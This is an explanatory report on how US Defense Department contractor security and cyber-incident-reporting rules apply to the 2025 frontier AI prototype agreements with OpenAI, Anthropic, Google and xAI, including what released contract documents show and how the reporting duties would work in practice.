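# How the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards brought defense-contractor security rules to frontier AI companies

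## What the Pentagon's contractor security rules protect

The US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, relies on private companies for weapons, parts, software and research. Those companies keep some of its sensitive information on their own computers. Since 2013, the department's contracts have required them to protect some of that information and report break-ins. In June and July 2025, the department gave prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Do security rules designed for conventional defense contractors protect what an AI company most needs to keep from a foreign government?

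The rules protect an AI developer's most valuable asset mostly as a side effect, because the Pentagon wrote them to protect the government's information on contractors' computers, and that asset usually belongs to the developer. According to the purpose clause of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), the regulation behind mandatory incident reporting, attacks on contractors' unclassified systems put defense information at risk and also threaten national and economic security. But the duties apply only to defense information and certain critical support for the armed forces, not to a contractor's other valuable assets.

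The rules can also cover information that a contractor develops itself, if it does so for the government's work, so ownership alone doesn't determine what they cover. The hard cases for AI companies involve this kind of information.

### What an AI developer has to lose

A frontier AI developer's main assets are these:

- model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model;
- training code and methods, the software and know-how for building the next model;
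- training data, the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns;
- customers' data, including whatever prompts and documents government users put into the service;
- computing infrastructure, the chips, data centers and networks on which models train and run.

The weights stand out because they combine much of the rest in files that a thief can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. It says that whoever steals them gets the company's "crown jewels" and an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. A developer that offers a model over the internet can refuse a request or close an account, but it has no such control over a copy on somebody else's machines.

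A state might also want them to speed up its own AI research. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, Banerjee imagines a model that makes its developer's AI research five times as fast. A country that lagged behind could steal the model, secretly use it in its own research and overtake the leader. Banerjee grants that a model without this effect may be less worth stealing. The country would also need enough chips to run the stolen model. Still, even a model that does nothing for AI research would spare a rival government much of the cost of training one.

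Methods are harder than model weights to steal all at once, but also harder to secure. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that methods are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Rules about computer systems can help protect a weights file, but they do little to stop a researcher from revealing methods in conversation.

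### What counts as protected information

Four definitions decide what the Pentagon's rules cover, and each builds on the one before or narrows it.

The broadest category is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. Before a presidential order of November 2010, agencies used more than 100 different markings for sensitive unclassified information, according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016). The order replaced these with one program for the whole executive branch. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information must pass two tests to count as CUI. First, the government, or someone acting for it, must have created the information or hold it. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to control it. An agency head's general authority to make decisions does not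 satisfy the second test, so an official cannot turn a document into CUI just by judging it important.

The same regulation expressly excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or was made or held for it. The regulation applies to companies through the agreements they sign rather than directly.

Covered defense information is the Defense Department's narrower category. It consists of controlled technical information and other kinds of CUI, and it must be connected to a defense agreement in one of two ways. Either the department identifies the information in the agreement and provides it to the contractor for the work, or the contractor collects, develops, receives, uses or stores it in support of that work. A company's own product can come under the rules in the second way.

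Controlled technical information is technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to controls on access or release. The Defense Department marks its technical documents with lettered distribution statements that show who may have them. Statement A approves public release and appears, for example, on the department's guide to its 2013 clause, *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015). Controlled technical information would meet the criteria for statements B through F if it were circulated. The definition excludes anything lawfully public without restrictions. The regulation's examples include engineering drawings, manuals, data sets and source code, so the definition could matter to AI companies.

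A covered contractor information system is an unclassified computer system that is owned by a contractor, or operated by or for one, and that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information.

For example, a machine shop might make a hinge for a military aircraft. The Defense Department sends it an engineering drawing with a distribution statement that restricts circulation, and identifies the drawing in the contract. The drawing is controlled technical information, and it is also covered defense information because the department provided it for the job. The shop then writes its own process sheet, listing the tools, speeds and order of steps for cutting the hinge. If the sheet's release is subject to similar controls, it is also covered defense information, even though the department has never seen it, because the shop developed it to perform the contract. The file server that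 holds both documents is a covered contractor information system.

The shop also has a drawing for a lawn-mower hinge, which it designed with its own money for a civilian customer. The drawing is not covered defense information, even if it is worth more to the shop than the whole defense contract, because no agency sent it or asked for it.

### How the rules grew

The Defense Department proposed its first safeguarding rule in June 2011, and it would have covered unclassified defense information much more broadly than the final rule did. Numerous respondents asked the department to wait because the government had not yet finished its CUI policy. The department issued a narrower final rule on November 18, 2013, amending the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), or DFARS, which contains its rules and standard clauses for procurement contracts. The final rule covered only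 unclassified controlled technical information, which the department considered most important and already had authority to protect. The department estimated that 6,555 contractors handled such information. Clause 252.204-7012, which came from that rule, is still the central one.

Congress meanwhile used the defense policy law for fiscal year 2013 to require contractors cleared to handle classified information to report penetrations of their networks. The law for fiscal year 2015 did the same for contractors whose support the Defense Department designates as critical to operations. The department carried out both provisions through an interim rule of August 26, 2015, which again amended its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015). It issued the rule without first seeking public comment, citing recent high-profile breaches of federal information.

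That rule extended the clause from controlled technical information to the larger category of covered defense information, and from the information itself to the whole contractor system that holds it. It also replaced an older table of security controls with NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting CUI on contractors' systems. The department raised its estimate of affected contractors to 10,000.

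A separate regulation followed in October 2015, and it matters more for the AI awards because it extended the reporting duty beyond procurement contracts. In the final version, the Defense Department (2016) specified that reporting applies to all forms of agreement, including grants and other transaction agreements. The 2025 AI awards were other transaction agreements, which are not procurement contracts.

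The Defense Department issued the final version of the procurement rule on October 21, 2016, in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016). Public comments on the rule raised the issue of which information the clause should cover, which now affects AI companies. Several respondents wanted it to cover only information that the department had marked or expressly identified. One suggested excluding a contractor's own information if the contractor never delivers it to the government. That exclusion would have settled much of the question of whether the clause covers model weights.

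The department accepted part of what the respondents wanted. It agreed to mark or identify the covered information it gives contractors, but it kept the second way information can qualify as covered. It described a "shared obligation" under which contractors must recognize and protect covered information they develop during the work, and it did not exclude undelivered information. The limit on export-controlled information was clearer. A company that protects such information for a defense project does not have to give the same information the same protection when it is unrelated to that project. Coverage therefore depends on the link to defense work, and neither ownership nor sensitivity is enough alone. The department also exempted contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which is relevant to a company that sells the same software to everybody.

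The Defense Department did have contractors' own secrets in mind to some degree. When small businesses complained about the cost, it answered that the standard would also better protect their intellectual property. This is only partly true, because the clause requires adequate security only on covered systems. If the machine shop keeps its lawn-mower drawing on the same server as the aircraft drawing, the safeguards for the aircraft drawing protect both, but the clause doesn't require any protection for a lawn-mower drawing kept on a separate server.

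The department also runs a voluntary program for exchanging cyber threat information with its contractors. The program began as a pilot in 2008 and opened more broadly in 2012, but only to contractors who could safeguard classified information. In 2015 the department extended it to any contractor with a clearance. By 2022, 45% of applicants were ineligible. A March 2024 amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities*, dropped the clearance requirement effective April 11. The program had about 1,000 participants at the time. The department estimated that the change made 68,000 more contractors eligible, in addition to the 12,000 who already were, and expected perhaps 8,000 in all to apply.

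To be eligible, a contractor must still own or operate a system that handles covered defense information. One commenter asked the department to admit companies that provide critical support but hold no such information, and the department replied that it would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies. By the same logic, an AI developer could not qualify just by having model weights.

The 80,000 contractors in these estimates are also the department's upper estimate of how many might have to report incidents under the DFARS clause. The department could not say how many of them hold covered defense information, because a contract can contain the clause without involving any such information.

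### Reporting, safeguarding and certification

Defense contractors can face three security obligations, and a company can owe one without the others. People often speak of "DFARS compliance" or "CMMC" as if there were only one.

Reporting means telling the Defense Department about a cyber incident, which is an action through computer networks that compromises a system or the information in it, or that harms or could harm either. Safeguarding means keeping covered systems up to a required standard, whether or not anyone attacks them. Certification means that before the department awards a company the work, the company has a recognized result, from its own assessment or someone else's, showing that it meets the standard.

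A contractor that provides operationally critical support, such as airlift or logistics that the armed forces depend on, must report a cyber incident that affects its ability to provide that support. But the Defense Department explained in 2016 that DFARS does not require the contractor to protect the systems it uses for that support just because the support is critical. The reporting requirement comes from a regulation that covers every form of agreement, while the safeguarding clause is part of the procurement rules.

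The department added certification last. In 2016 respondents asked who would verify that contractors met the standard, and the department answered that the rule required no certification "of any kind" and that a company agreed to comply by signing the contract. The department later built the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to check compliance. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in June 2026, keeps the 2016 definition of covered defense information and puts CMMC in its own section, apart from safeguarding and reporting. According to the Defense Department's *About CMMC* page, the department suspended the program's second phase on July 13, 2026 but left the first phase's self-assessments in place. Because safeguarding and reporting are separate from CMMC, a contractor that already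 owed either under its agreement still owed it after the suspension.

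## The 2025 awards and the kind of agreement they used

Most of a defense contractor's security duties come from clauses in procurement contracts. The Defense Department used another kind of agreement for the 2025 AI awards, so the companies did not automatically take on all of those duties.

### Four awards of up to $200 million

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), formed in 2022 from several earlier AI programs, made the first award, to OpenAI, in mid-June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, the work would include AI agents, which carry out routine tasks partly on their own. A CDAO official expected to announce deals with other developers within weeks.

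On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced the full group of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with an award ceiling of $200 million. It wanted AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The announcement also lists other ways the department's staff could already use commercial models, such as an Army workspace and the Maven Smart System. The terms of the four awards therefore don't necessarily apply to models the department gets by another route.

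Some of the developers planned to adapt their models for this market. Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data," meaning existing models trained further on the department's own material. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI planned custom models for national security customers, including some for classified settings. A model made for the department is more likely to raise questions under the security rules than one a company sells to everyone.

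The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most that the department may spend under an agreement. The title of an announcement by Google's Kelly (2025), *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, omits the word "ceiling," though the text includes it. According to the contract database record HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the department obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1% of the ceiling. It obligated the same sum to Anthropic, and the Google record lists that sum as the agreement's value. The remaining 99% depended on what the department later decided to buy.

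OpenAI's award resembled other large Pentagon technology contracts more than Breaking Defense's contrast between them suggested. Those contracts often run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum. The department had also guaranteed only a small part of OpenAI's award, and it later extended the agreement from June 2026 to June 2027. By March 31, 2026, the award's recorded value had risen by one dollar.

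That record may not show all the money. The department had expanded OpenAI's work by then, so either the expansion cost almost nothing under this agreement or the payments are recorded elsewhere. Public records of such deals can be hard to find. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson describes a separate $3.5 million contract whose record is visible only after logging in to a federal website. Poulson calls it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, which is consistent with the department having paid little under the 2025 award.

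Where the records give a term for the other agreements, it is also two years. The department's notice for Anthropic gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the agreement as running from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027, and Anthropic described it as a two-year agreement.

The awards were small for companies of this size. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million would equal only 2% of the annual revenue OpenAI claimed at the time. A company that doesn't need a customer's money can bargain harder over terms, and these agreements left most terms to negotiation.

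Some of the agreements are with a legal entity other than the company best known for the models. OpenAI's agreement is with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists Google Public Sector LLC. Anthropic signed in its own name. The fourth record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, lists AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. This record is probably for the xAI award, since its number directly follows the other three and the month and amount match.

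If a separate company signs, the security terms can still reach the systems on which its parent trains models, at least if the parties use the Defense Department's standard definition of a covered system. That definition includes systems that someone else operates for the contractor. It would not include a parent's training cluster that never handles covered defense information.

### Why the department uses other transactions

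An other transaction agreement is a binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Defense Department use one for a prototype project. The project must directly help the department's personnel carry out their missions, or improve systems that the armed forces use or the department plans to buy or develop. The 2025 notices describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards as "fixed amount" prototype agreements, and the department paid for them from its research and development budget.

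Congress created this option because procurement rules had become an obstacle. *Other Transaction Agreements*, a training course from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), traces the growth of those rules after the Second World War. They had doubled to more than 600 pages by 1951 and reached 3,000 by 1974. Congress gave DARPA authority to make other transactions in 1989 and extended it to the rest of the Defense Department in 1991. It authorized DARPA to use them for prototypes in 1994 and gave the whole department that authority in 1996.

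The course also explains why commercial technology companies avoid ordinary defense contracts. Procurement is slow, and regulations fix terms that a company would expect to negotiate. When the government bases prices on costs, a company may need special accounting and audit systems. The government may also demand more intellectual property than the company wants to give up, which is a serious concern for an AI developer because its model weights and the methods behind them are most of what it has to sell.

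A flexible agreement doesn't remove every objection to defense work. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) discusses Project Maven, in which Google used machine learning to identify objects for the Defense Department. Some of Google's staff clashed with management over whether to do the work at all, and an other transaction would not have settled that dispute.

### Which rules fall away

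The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and its defense supplement, DFARS, do not apply to other transactions. So the DFARS clauses that require contractors to safeguard covered defense information (252.204-7012) and that cover CMMC certification bind an AI developer under such an agreement only if the parties write them in.

DARPA's list of rules that don't apply is much longer. It includes the law that requires competition in contracting, the cost accounting standards, the usual procedures for disputes and bid protests, and the law on patents from federally funded research. The government also loses its standard rights to change the work or end the contract for convenience, though the parties can agree on similar rights. The developer no longer has to include a standard set of clauses in its subcontracts, so if it hires another company to process defense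 data, the agreement itself has to specify how that company must protect the data.

Other laws continue to apply. A developer that falsely tells the government it meets a security standard it agreed to can face prosecution for false statements or false claims. Export controls, civil rights law and environmental law apply as they would to anyone doing business in the United States. The Defense Department's separate regulation on reporting cyber incidents also covers other transactions.

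For everything else, the parties have to agree on security terms themselves. They might copy the DFARS safeguarding clause word for word, limit it to certain systems, or use a different standard that the company already meets for commercial customers. They can also settle questions the standard clause leaves uncertain, such as whether a model the developer adapts for the department counts as covered information.

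The department's *Appendix II Sample TIA V May 2025* (2025) shows one way to include such terms. It is a sample technology investment agreement, which supports industry and is a different arrangement from the one used for the AI prototypes. One article covers safeguarding covered defense information and reporting cyber incidents, and others cover counterfeit electronic parts and banned telecommunications equipment. The department had therefore drafted language for applying these duties outside procurement contracts shortly before the AI awards, but the sample doesn't show whether it used that language with OpenAI or the others.

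DARPA's course describes a disagreement about whether this freedom is wise. Supporters argue that the parties can change the terms to suit whoever bears most of the risk. Critics reply that removing the rigidity of procurement may also remove its safeguards. Both arguments apply to AI. An other transaction could protect model weights better than the DFARS clause does, because the parties could explicitly require security for the weights even where they contain no defense information. But the department does not have to ask for this, and a developer may not want the government to set rules for its most valuable systems.

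### From prototype to production

A successful prototype can lead to a much larger purchase. Section 4022(f) lets the department move from a prototype agreement to production without a new competition if it chose the developer competitively and the developer successfully completed the prototype. HigherGov's records list the OpenAI and Anthropic awards as competed, so both appear to meet the first condition.

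The department can set up the production stage as either a new other transaction or a procurement contract. If it chooses an other transaction, the parties negotiate the security terms again. Because more of its people would rely on the product, the department might then ask for more than it did for a prototype, but it would also find it harder to end the deal.

Under a procurement contract, the acquisition rules would apply, and the contract would normally include the safeguarding clause whether or not the developer wanted it. The developer would then have to protect any of its systems that held covered defense information and pass the clause on to subcontractors who handled it. Competitors could also challenge the award through the ordinary protest procedure.

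Even then, a developer that sold the department the same model it sells to everybody could try to avoid the clause by claiming the exemption for off-the-shelf items. That would be harder to argue if the developer had fine-tuned the model on defense data.

In 2026 the department seems to have extended the existing agreements rather than replacing them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* announced a deal to put its models into classified environments, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the surveillance limits that followed as an amendment to the existing contract. Rappler reported that a Google spokesperson also called Google's classified deal an amendment. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov still listed OpenAI's agreement as a prototype other transaction. If these descriptions are right, moving to more sensitive work did not by itself bring in the DFARS clauses, and the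 negotiated terms still mattered.

### What the released agreements show

Some of those terms are public because The Intercept, a news organization, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In 2026 it obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The records include the original 2025 paperwork for all four developers and some later amendments.

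The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to warfighting, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The contracts also call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This wording suggests the department expected the companies to improve the models during the work, not just give its staff access to a finished service.

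Much of the rest is advice and training. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join the department in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The companies were to train military staff and forecast the risks of their next models, so that new capabilities would not surprise the department. Google was also to brief the department on how adversaries use AI.

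Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected to the risk forecasts. Khlaaf argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports the risks of its own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The same objection applies to information security, because a developer has reasons to play down weaknesses that might lose it a customer. A promise of good security is therefore more credible if the department can check it.

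The most important provision for the security rules is one on information sharing, which appears in all four agreements. It lets the department give the companies data sets for testing models on defense tasks, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies give the department feedback on its AI strategy and information about their models' performance and likely future uses.

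Under the provision, protected information can reach an AI company's computers. For example, the department might prepare test questions from sensitive but unclassified maintenance reports, mark the questions as CUI, identify them in the agreement and send them to a developer. Under the department's definitions, the questions would then be covered defense information, and the unclassified company server that stores them would be a covered system. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a weights file on a different server, because the department didn't send it and it may have nothing to do with the test.

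But the provision only permits this kind of sharing. The Intercept's account does not establish which data sets any company received, or whether the department marked them as CUI. Some could have been harmless. The fine-tuning that Anthropic described would connect defense data more closely to the model, because it uses that data to change the weights.

Later versions of the contracts expanded the projects, adding items for the companies to deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military organizations, including combatant commands. Engineers there will learn information that never passes through a company server, and a clause about computer systems would not cover it.

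The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight," which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but those sets are less complete. The Intercept had received OpenAI's agreement for classified networks and was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether OpenAI accepted closer oversight.

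One of the OpenAI documents, labeled P00003, is in dispute. It calls for "OpenAI Mission Models," defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates," meaning they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a separate document shows that both sides agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026.

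The government changed its account of the disputed document. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so its reading calls for some care, but the reversal came from the government's lawyer and concerned the government's own records.

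The disputed document alone is not a safe basis for inferring that OpenAI has any duty. However, the signed February 27 agreement, which no one has called a draft, has a heading for the testing and refinement of OpenAI Mission Models. The government redacted everything under that heading, so the public cannot tell how these models differ from the company's other models or who holds the weights.

### The security terms that remain unknown

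The Intercept's two articles describe no clause in the agreements on cybersecurity, CUI, incident reporting or data rights. This is weak evidence that the agreements lack such clauses, because the articles are mainly about how the military may use the models. A reporter focused on that could easily pass over a standard security clause, and other security clauses may be redacted.

The missing terms would answer several practical questions:

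- A cybersecurity clause would say what standard the developer must meet, and whether it applies to the whole company or only to systems that hold defense information.
- A clause on CUI would say who has to mark information, and might say whether a developer must treat its own work for the department as controlled.
- An incident clause could set a deadline for reports and decide whether an attack on model weights counts when no defense data is involved.
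- A data rights clause would say what the government may copy, use or pass on, and whether the developer must hand over any weights.

Data rights affect security because each delivered copy is another one to protect. DARPA's course advises negotiators for a prototype to focus on the rights the government needs to operate and maintain it. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the government may need only access. Running a model on a closed military network would require a copy of the weights there, even if the developer still owned them. Someone would have to secure that copy, and the agreement is the natural place to assign that responsibility.

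## When an AI company must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon

An AI company can be required to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department even though its 2025 agreement is not a procurement contract. The duty comes from *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, section 236.4 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. This regulation is separate from the procurement rules and expressly covers other transaction agreements.

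The duty applies when covered defense information sits on or passes through the company's covered systems, or when the company provides operationally critical support, a narrow category of help with military transport and logistics. Otherwise, the company does not have to report even a serious break-in under this regulation.

A company that holds no defense information when it signs might receive a marked test dataset six months later under the information-sharing provision in all four agreements. From then on, its agreement must include the reporting duty.

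### When an agreement omits or changes the duty

Under the regulation, officials must put the reporting requirement into the agreement, either by referring to the regulation or by writing out matching terms, and the company must then report when it discovers an incident.

If an official forgot to include the requirement, the company would probably still have to report, but it could dispute this. The regulation's purpose clause requires "all DoD contractors" to report, and the Code of Federal Regulations defines a contractor as anyone outside the government who has accepted any type of agreement to provide the department with research, supplies or services. But in its answers to public comments in the Federal Register (2016), the department described the section as a mandate to include the requirements in agreements. Congress's two reporting statutes also cover only contractors with security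 clearances and contractors that the department designates as operationally critical. A company outside both groups could argue that it never agreed to report. Section 236.4 sets no penalty of its own, so the duty would be harder to enforce without a clause in the agreement.

Under the department's guidance for procurement contracts, the contracting officer must check that the contract contains the DFARS reporting clause before the department assesses the damage from an incident. If the clause is missing, the officer must warn colleagues that the assessment may count as a change to the contract, which could let the company ask for more money.

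An agreement can also change the reporting duty. Its terms prevail where they conflict with the regulation, but only if the law allowed the parties to include them. A 24-hour deadline would probably be valid. A term exempting all test datasets from reporting would be more doubtful, because the regulation requires the agreement's reporting terms to be identical to its own. The department has not explained in general which variations the law allows, and said in 2016 that this depends on the nature of each agreement.

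At least some agreements outside procurement contain the reporting duty. CapEdge, a website that collects company filings, reproduces one from a company's 2022 annual report. The agreement copies the department's definitions, including the 72-hour deadline, but uses "recipient" instead of "contractor".

Procurement contracts impose the reporting duty through clause 252.204-7012. The version in force at the time of the AI awards, the DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), combines the reporting steps with a separate duty to safeguard covered systems. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), which put the July 2026 suspension of CMMC's second phase into the procurement rules, left the reporting steps in place. Section 236.4 lacks the clause's exemption for off-the-shelf items, though a company that sells only an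 off-the-shelf product may never receive covered defense information.

### What counts as an incident

A company may have to report an incident without proof that anybody stole anything, because potential harm is enough. A "compromise" also counts, which includes a violation of a system's security policy in which unauthorized disclosure, copying, alteration or loss may have occurred.

In 2016 one respondent asked the department to limit reporting to successful penetrations. Another warned that including policy violations would produce too many reports. The department kept the definition, which it had taken from a standard government glossary, and replied that the reports would not overwhelm it. Lawyers at Covington pointed out in Inside Government Contracts (2016) that the definition might include violations of internal procedures or a simple breach of a firewall. A minor violation that could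 not have exposed or changed anything should fall outside the definition, but a company often can't establish that within three days.

The definition doesn't require an outside attacker or a bad motive. If an engineer uploads a protected dataset to a public website by mistake, the company must report it. The same is probably true if one of the company's own AI agents sends the dataset to an outside server. But if a researcher describes the dataset to a friend in person, that isn't a cyber incident, because the researcher didn't use a computer network.

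### Seventy-two hours and ninety days

Suppose an AI company keeps a defense evaluation dataset, such as the CUI test questions about maintenance described earlier, on an unclassified server. On Friday, February 20, 2026, an intruder logs in to the server with an engineer's stolen password. Nobody at the company notices, so the company has no reporting deadline yet.

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 3, a security analyst finds the login and sees that the intruder opened the dataset. The company has 72 hours from discovery, including weekends, so its report is due by 9 a.m. on Friday, March 6.

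The regulation doesn't define "discovery". If an automated alarm went off on Sunday and nobody looked at it until Tuesday, the department could argue that the reporting period began on Sunday. A cautious company would count from the earlier time.

The company must first review its systems for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information, and identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts. It doesn't have to finish this review before reporting. When a respondent questioned whether the 72-hour deadline was practical, the department answered that contractors should report what they know by then and send updates later. The department had used the same deadline in its voluntary threat-sharing program since the 2008 pilot.

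On the afternoon of Thursday, March 5, the company files its report through a Defense Department website. On the form, it assesses the incident's effects, describes the intruder's technique and summarizes the compromised information. Filing requires an account with the department's procurement system, which a company new to defense work would benefit from setting up in advance. The company can authorize an outside security firm to file for it.

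The remaining duties begin around the time of the report and can continue for months:

- **Malicious software.** If the company finds and isolates any, it must send it to the DoD Cyber Crime Center for analysis. The DFARS clause forbids sending it to the contracting officer.
- **System images.** The company must keep copies of the contents of the affected systems, along with its records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after filing. In the example, this period runs to June 3. It gives the department time to request the material or decline it.
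- **Forensic access.** If the department asks, the company must provide any further information or equipment that a forensic analysis requires.
- **Damage assessment.** The department may study how the incident affects defense programs, research or the ability to fight, and ask for the material the company kept. In the example, officials might want to know whether the questions reveal which aircraft parts fail most often. The assessment is not meant to measure the company's own losses.

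The two reporting statutes limit forensic access more tightly than the regulation does. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems*, a designated contractor must give access only so the department can determine whether an intruder took information created by or for it, and which information. The U.S. Code's *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023) sets the same limit for contractors with clearances. The regulation requires whatever access is "necessary to conduct a forensic analysis." The Covington lawyers thought even this wording might help a company resist a request for broad access to its systems.

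Subcontractors can have the same duties. Suppose the AI company had hired a data-labeling firm to check the test questions, and the firm kept a copy on its own server. The AI company would have to pass the reporting requirement on to the firm. If an intruder entered that server, the firm would have to report directly to both the department and the AI company, and give the AI company the department's incident number. When a respondent asked in 2016 whether internet service providers count as subcontractors, the department replied that it depends on the service and told contractors to ask the official in charge of their agreement.

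### What the review finds elsewhere

On Wednesday, March 4, the company learns that the stolen password also worked on three other machines in its network. The first is a test server where an engineer had left a copy of some of the defense questions. The second holds payroll records, and the third holds unreleased training code.

The company must examine all three for any other covered defense information that the intruder compromised, because the review extends to other systems the intruder may have accessed as a result of the incident. The forgotten copy makes the test server a covered system too, so the company should add the server to the report.

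The payroll records don't become covered defense information just because the same intruder took them. Neither does the training code, though some of an AI company's work might qualify on its own. The company can still tell the department about these losses, and the regulation encourages it to share information that could help others defend themselves. Other laws may require it to report the payroll theft elsewhere.

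The duty to preserve evidence may go further than the duty to report. The company must keep images of the "known affected information systems" that its review identifies, which could include the server with the training code because the wording is not limited to systems with defense information. But the department's right to request "media" covers only devices that hold covered defense information within a covered system. To examine the training-code server, the department would probably have to show that its forensic analysis required access. Keeping the images could still be expensive if an intruder had moved through a large training cluster.

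### Could an AI service be operationally critical?

A company that provides operationally critical support would have to report ransomware that shut down the service, even if it held no defense information.

The category covers only supplies or services that the government has designated as critical for airlift, sealift, transport that combines several modes, or logistical support. They must also be essential to mobilizing, deploying or sustaining the armed forces in a contingency operation, such as a war. A model that summarizes intelligence reports would not qualify, even if commanders relied on it every day.

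A logistics model might qualify as operationally critical support if the department used it to decide which supplies to load on which ships during a mobilization and had no other way to plan as quickly. The definition refers to services critical *for* logistical support, so a planning service could arguably qualify without moving any cargo itself. The Intercept found logistics among the intended uses of the 2025 prototypes. But a prototype is less likely than a finished product to be essential to an operation, and the department has not publicly announced such a designation for any AI model.

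Whether a model is essential also depends on how easily the department could replace it. In March 2026 the department banned Anthropic's services after a dispute over their permitted uses, and it quickly reached deals with the other three developers to put their models on classified networks, which suggests that it can change suppliers. But The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran despite the ban, so changing suppliers during a war may be harder.

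The statute requires the department to have a process for designating contractors in this category and notifying them. Under the DFARS clause, the contract must also identify the critical support. In 2016 the department was still developing its notification procedures, and it told contractors who were unsure of their status to ask.

Designation would not make every theft reportable. The statute requires a designated contractor to report each incident on any of its networks, but the regulation is narrower. Where no defense information is involved, it covers only incidents that affect the contractor's ability to provide the support. An intruder who copied files, even model weights, while the service ran normally might not affect that ability.

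### What the government can do with a report

The government may share information from a report well beyond the officials who manage the agreement. How freely it can share that information depends on whether it counts as created by or for the department.

The report counts as information created for the department, even though the company writes it, so the government may use it for any lawful purpose, subject to other legal restrictions. The company's own files, such as training code in a system image, don't count unless the company created them for the department. If they don't count, the department may release information from them to outsiders only for certain purposes, including diagnosing or stopping cyber incidents, law enforcement, counterintelligence and national security. It may also share the information with organizations whose missions the incident could affect and with contractors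 that help it handle reports.

The 2013 statute on cleared contractors originally barred the department from releasing a contractor's own information outside the department without the contractor's approval. In 2015, Congress replaced that requirement with a list of permitted recipients and purposes. When a respondent asked the department in 2016 to use reports only for cybersecurity, the department refused because the amended statutes allow other uses.

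The government must protect a company's trade secrets from unauthorized use or release, and may include in an authorized release only what its purpose requires. The company should mark its secrets as far as practicable, but the government must protect them even if they are unmarked. Marking matters in practice because an image of a whole server can contain far more files than anyone could check. People can also request reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government must notify the company when they do.

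An AI developer might worry most about the outside contractors that analyze incidents for the department, since one of them could be a competitor or work for one. The rules allow these contractors to use the information only to help the government, and their employees must accept confidentiality obligations. If a contractor breaks the rules, the developer can sue it directly, although a lawsuit can't undo a competitor's knowledge of a training method. A developer that considers some information too sensitive to share can object to the official in charge of its agreement, then use whatever dispute procedure the agreement provides. The usual procedure for procurement disputes doesn't apply to other transactions, so a developer has good reason to negotiate one in advance.

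A report can also lead officials to examine the company's security. Under the procurement rules, the Cyber Crime Center sends the report to the contracting officers named in it. Officials may not treat the report alone as evidence that the company failed to provide adequate security, but they can open a compliance assessment and ask how the company had implemented the required safeguards when the incident happened.

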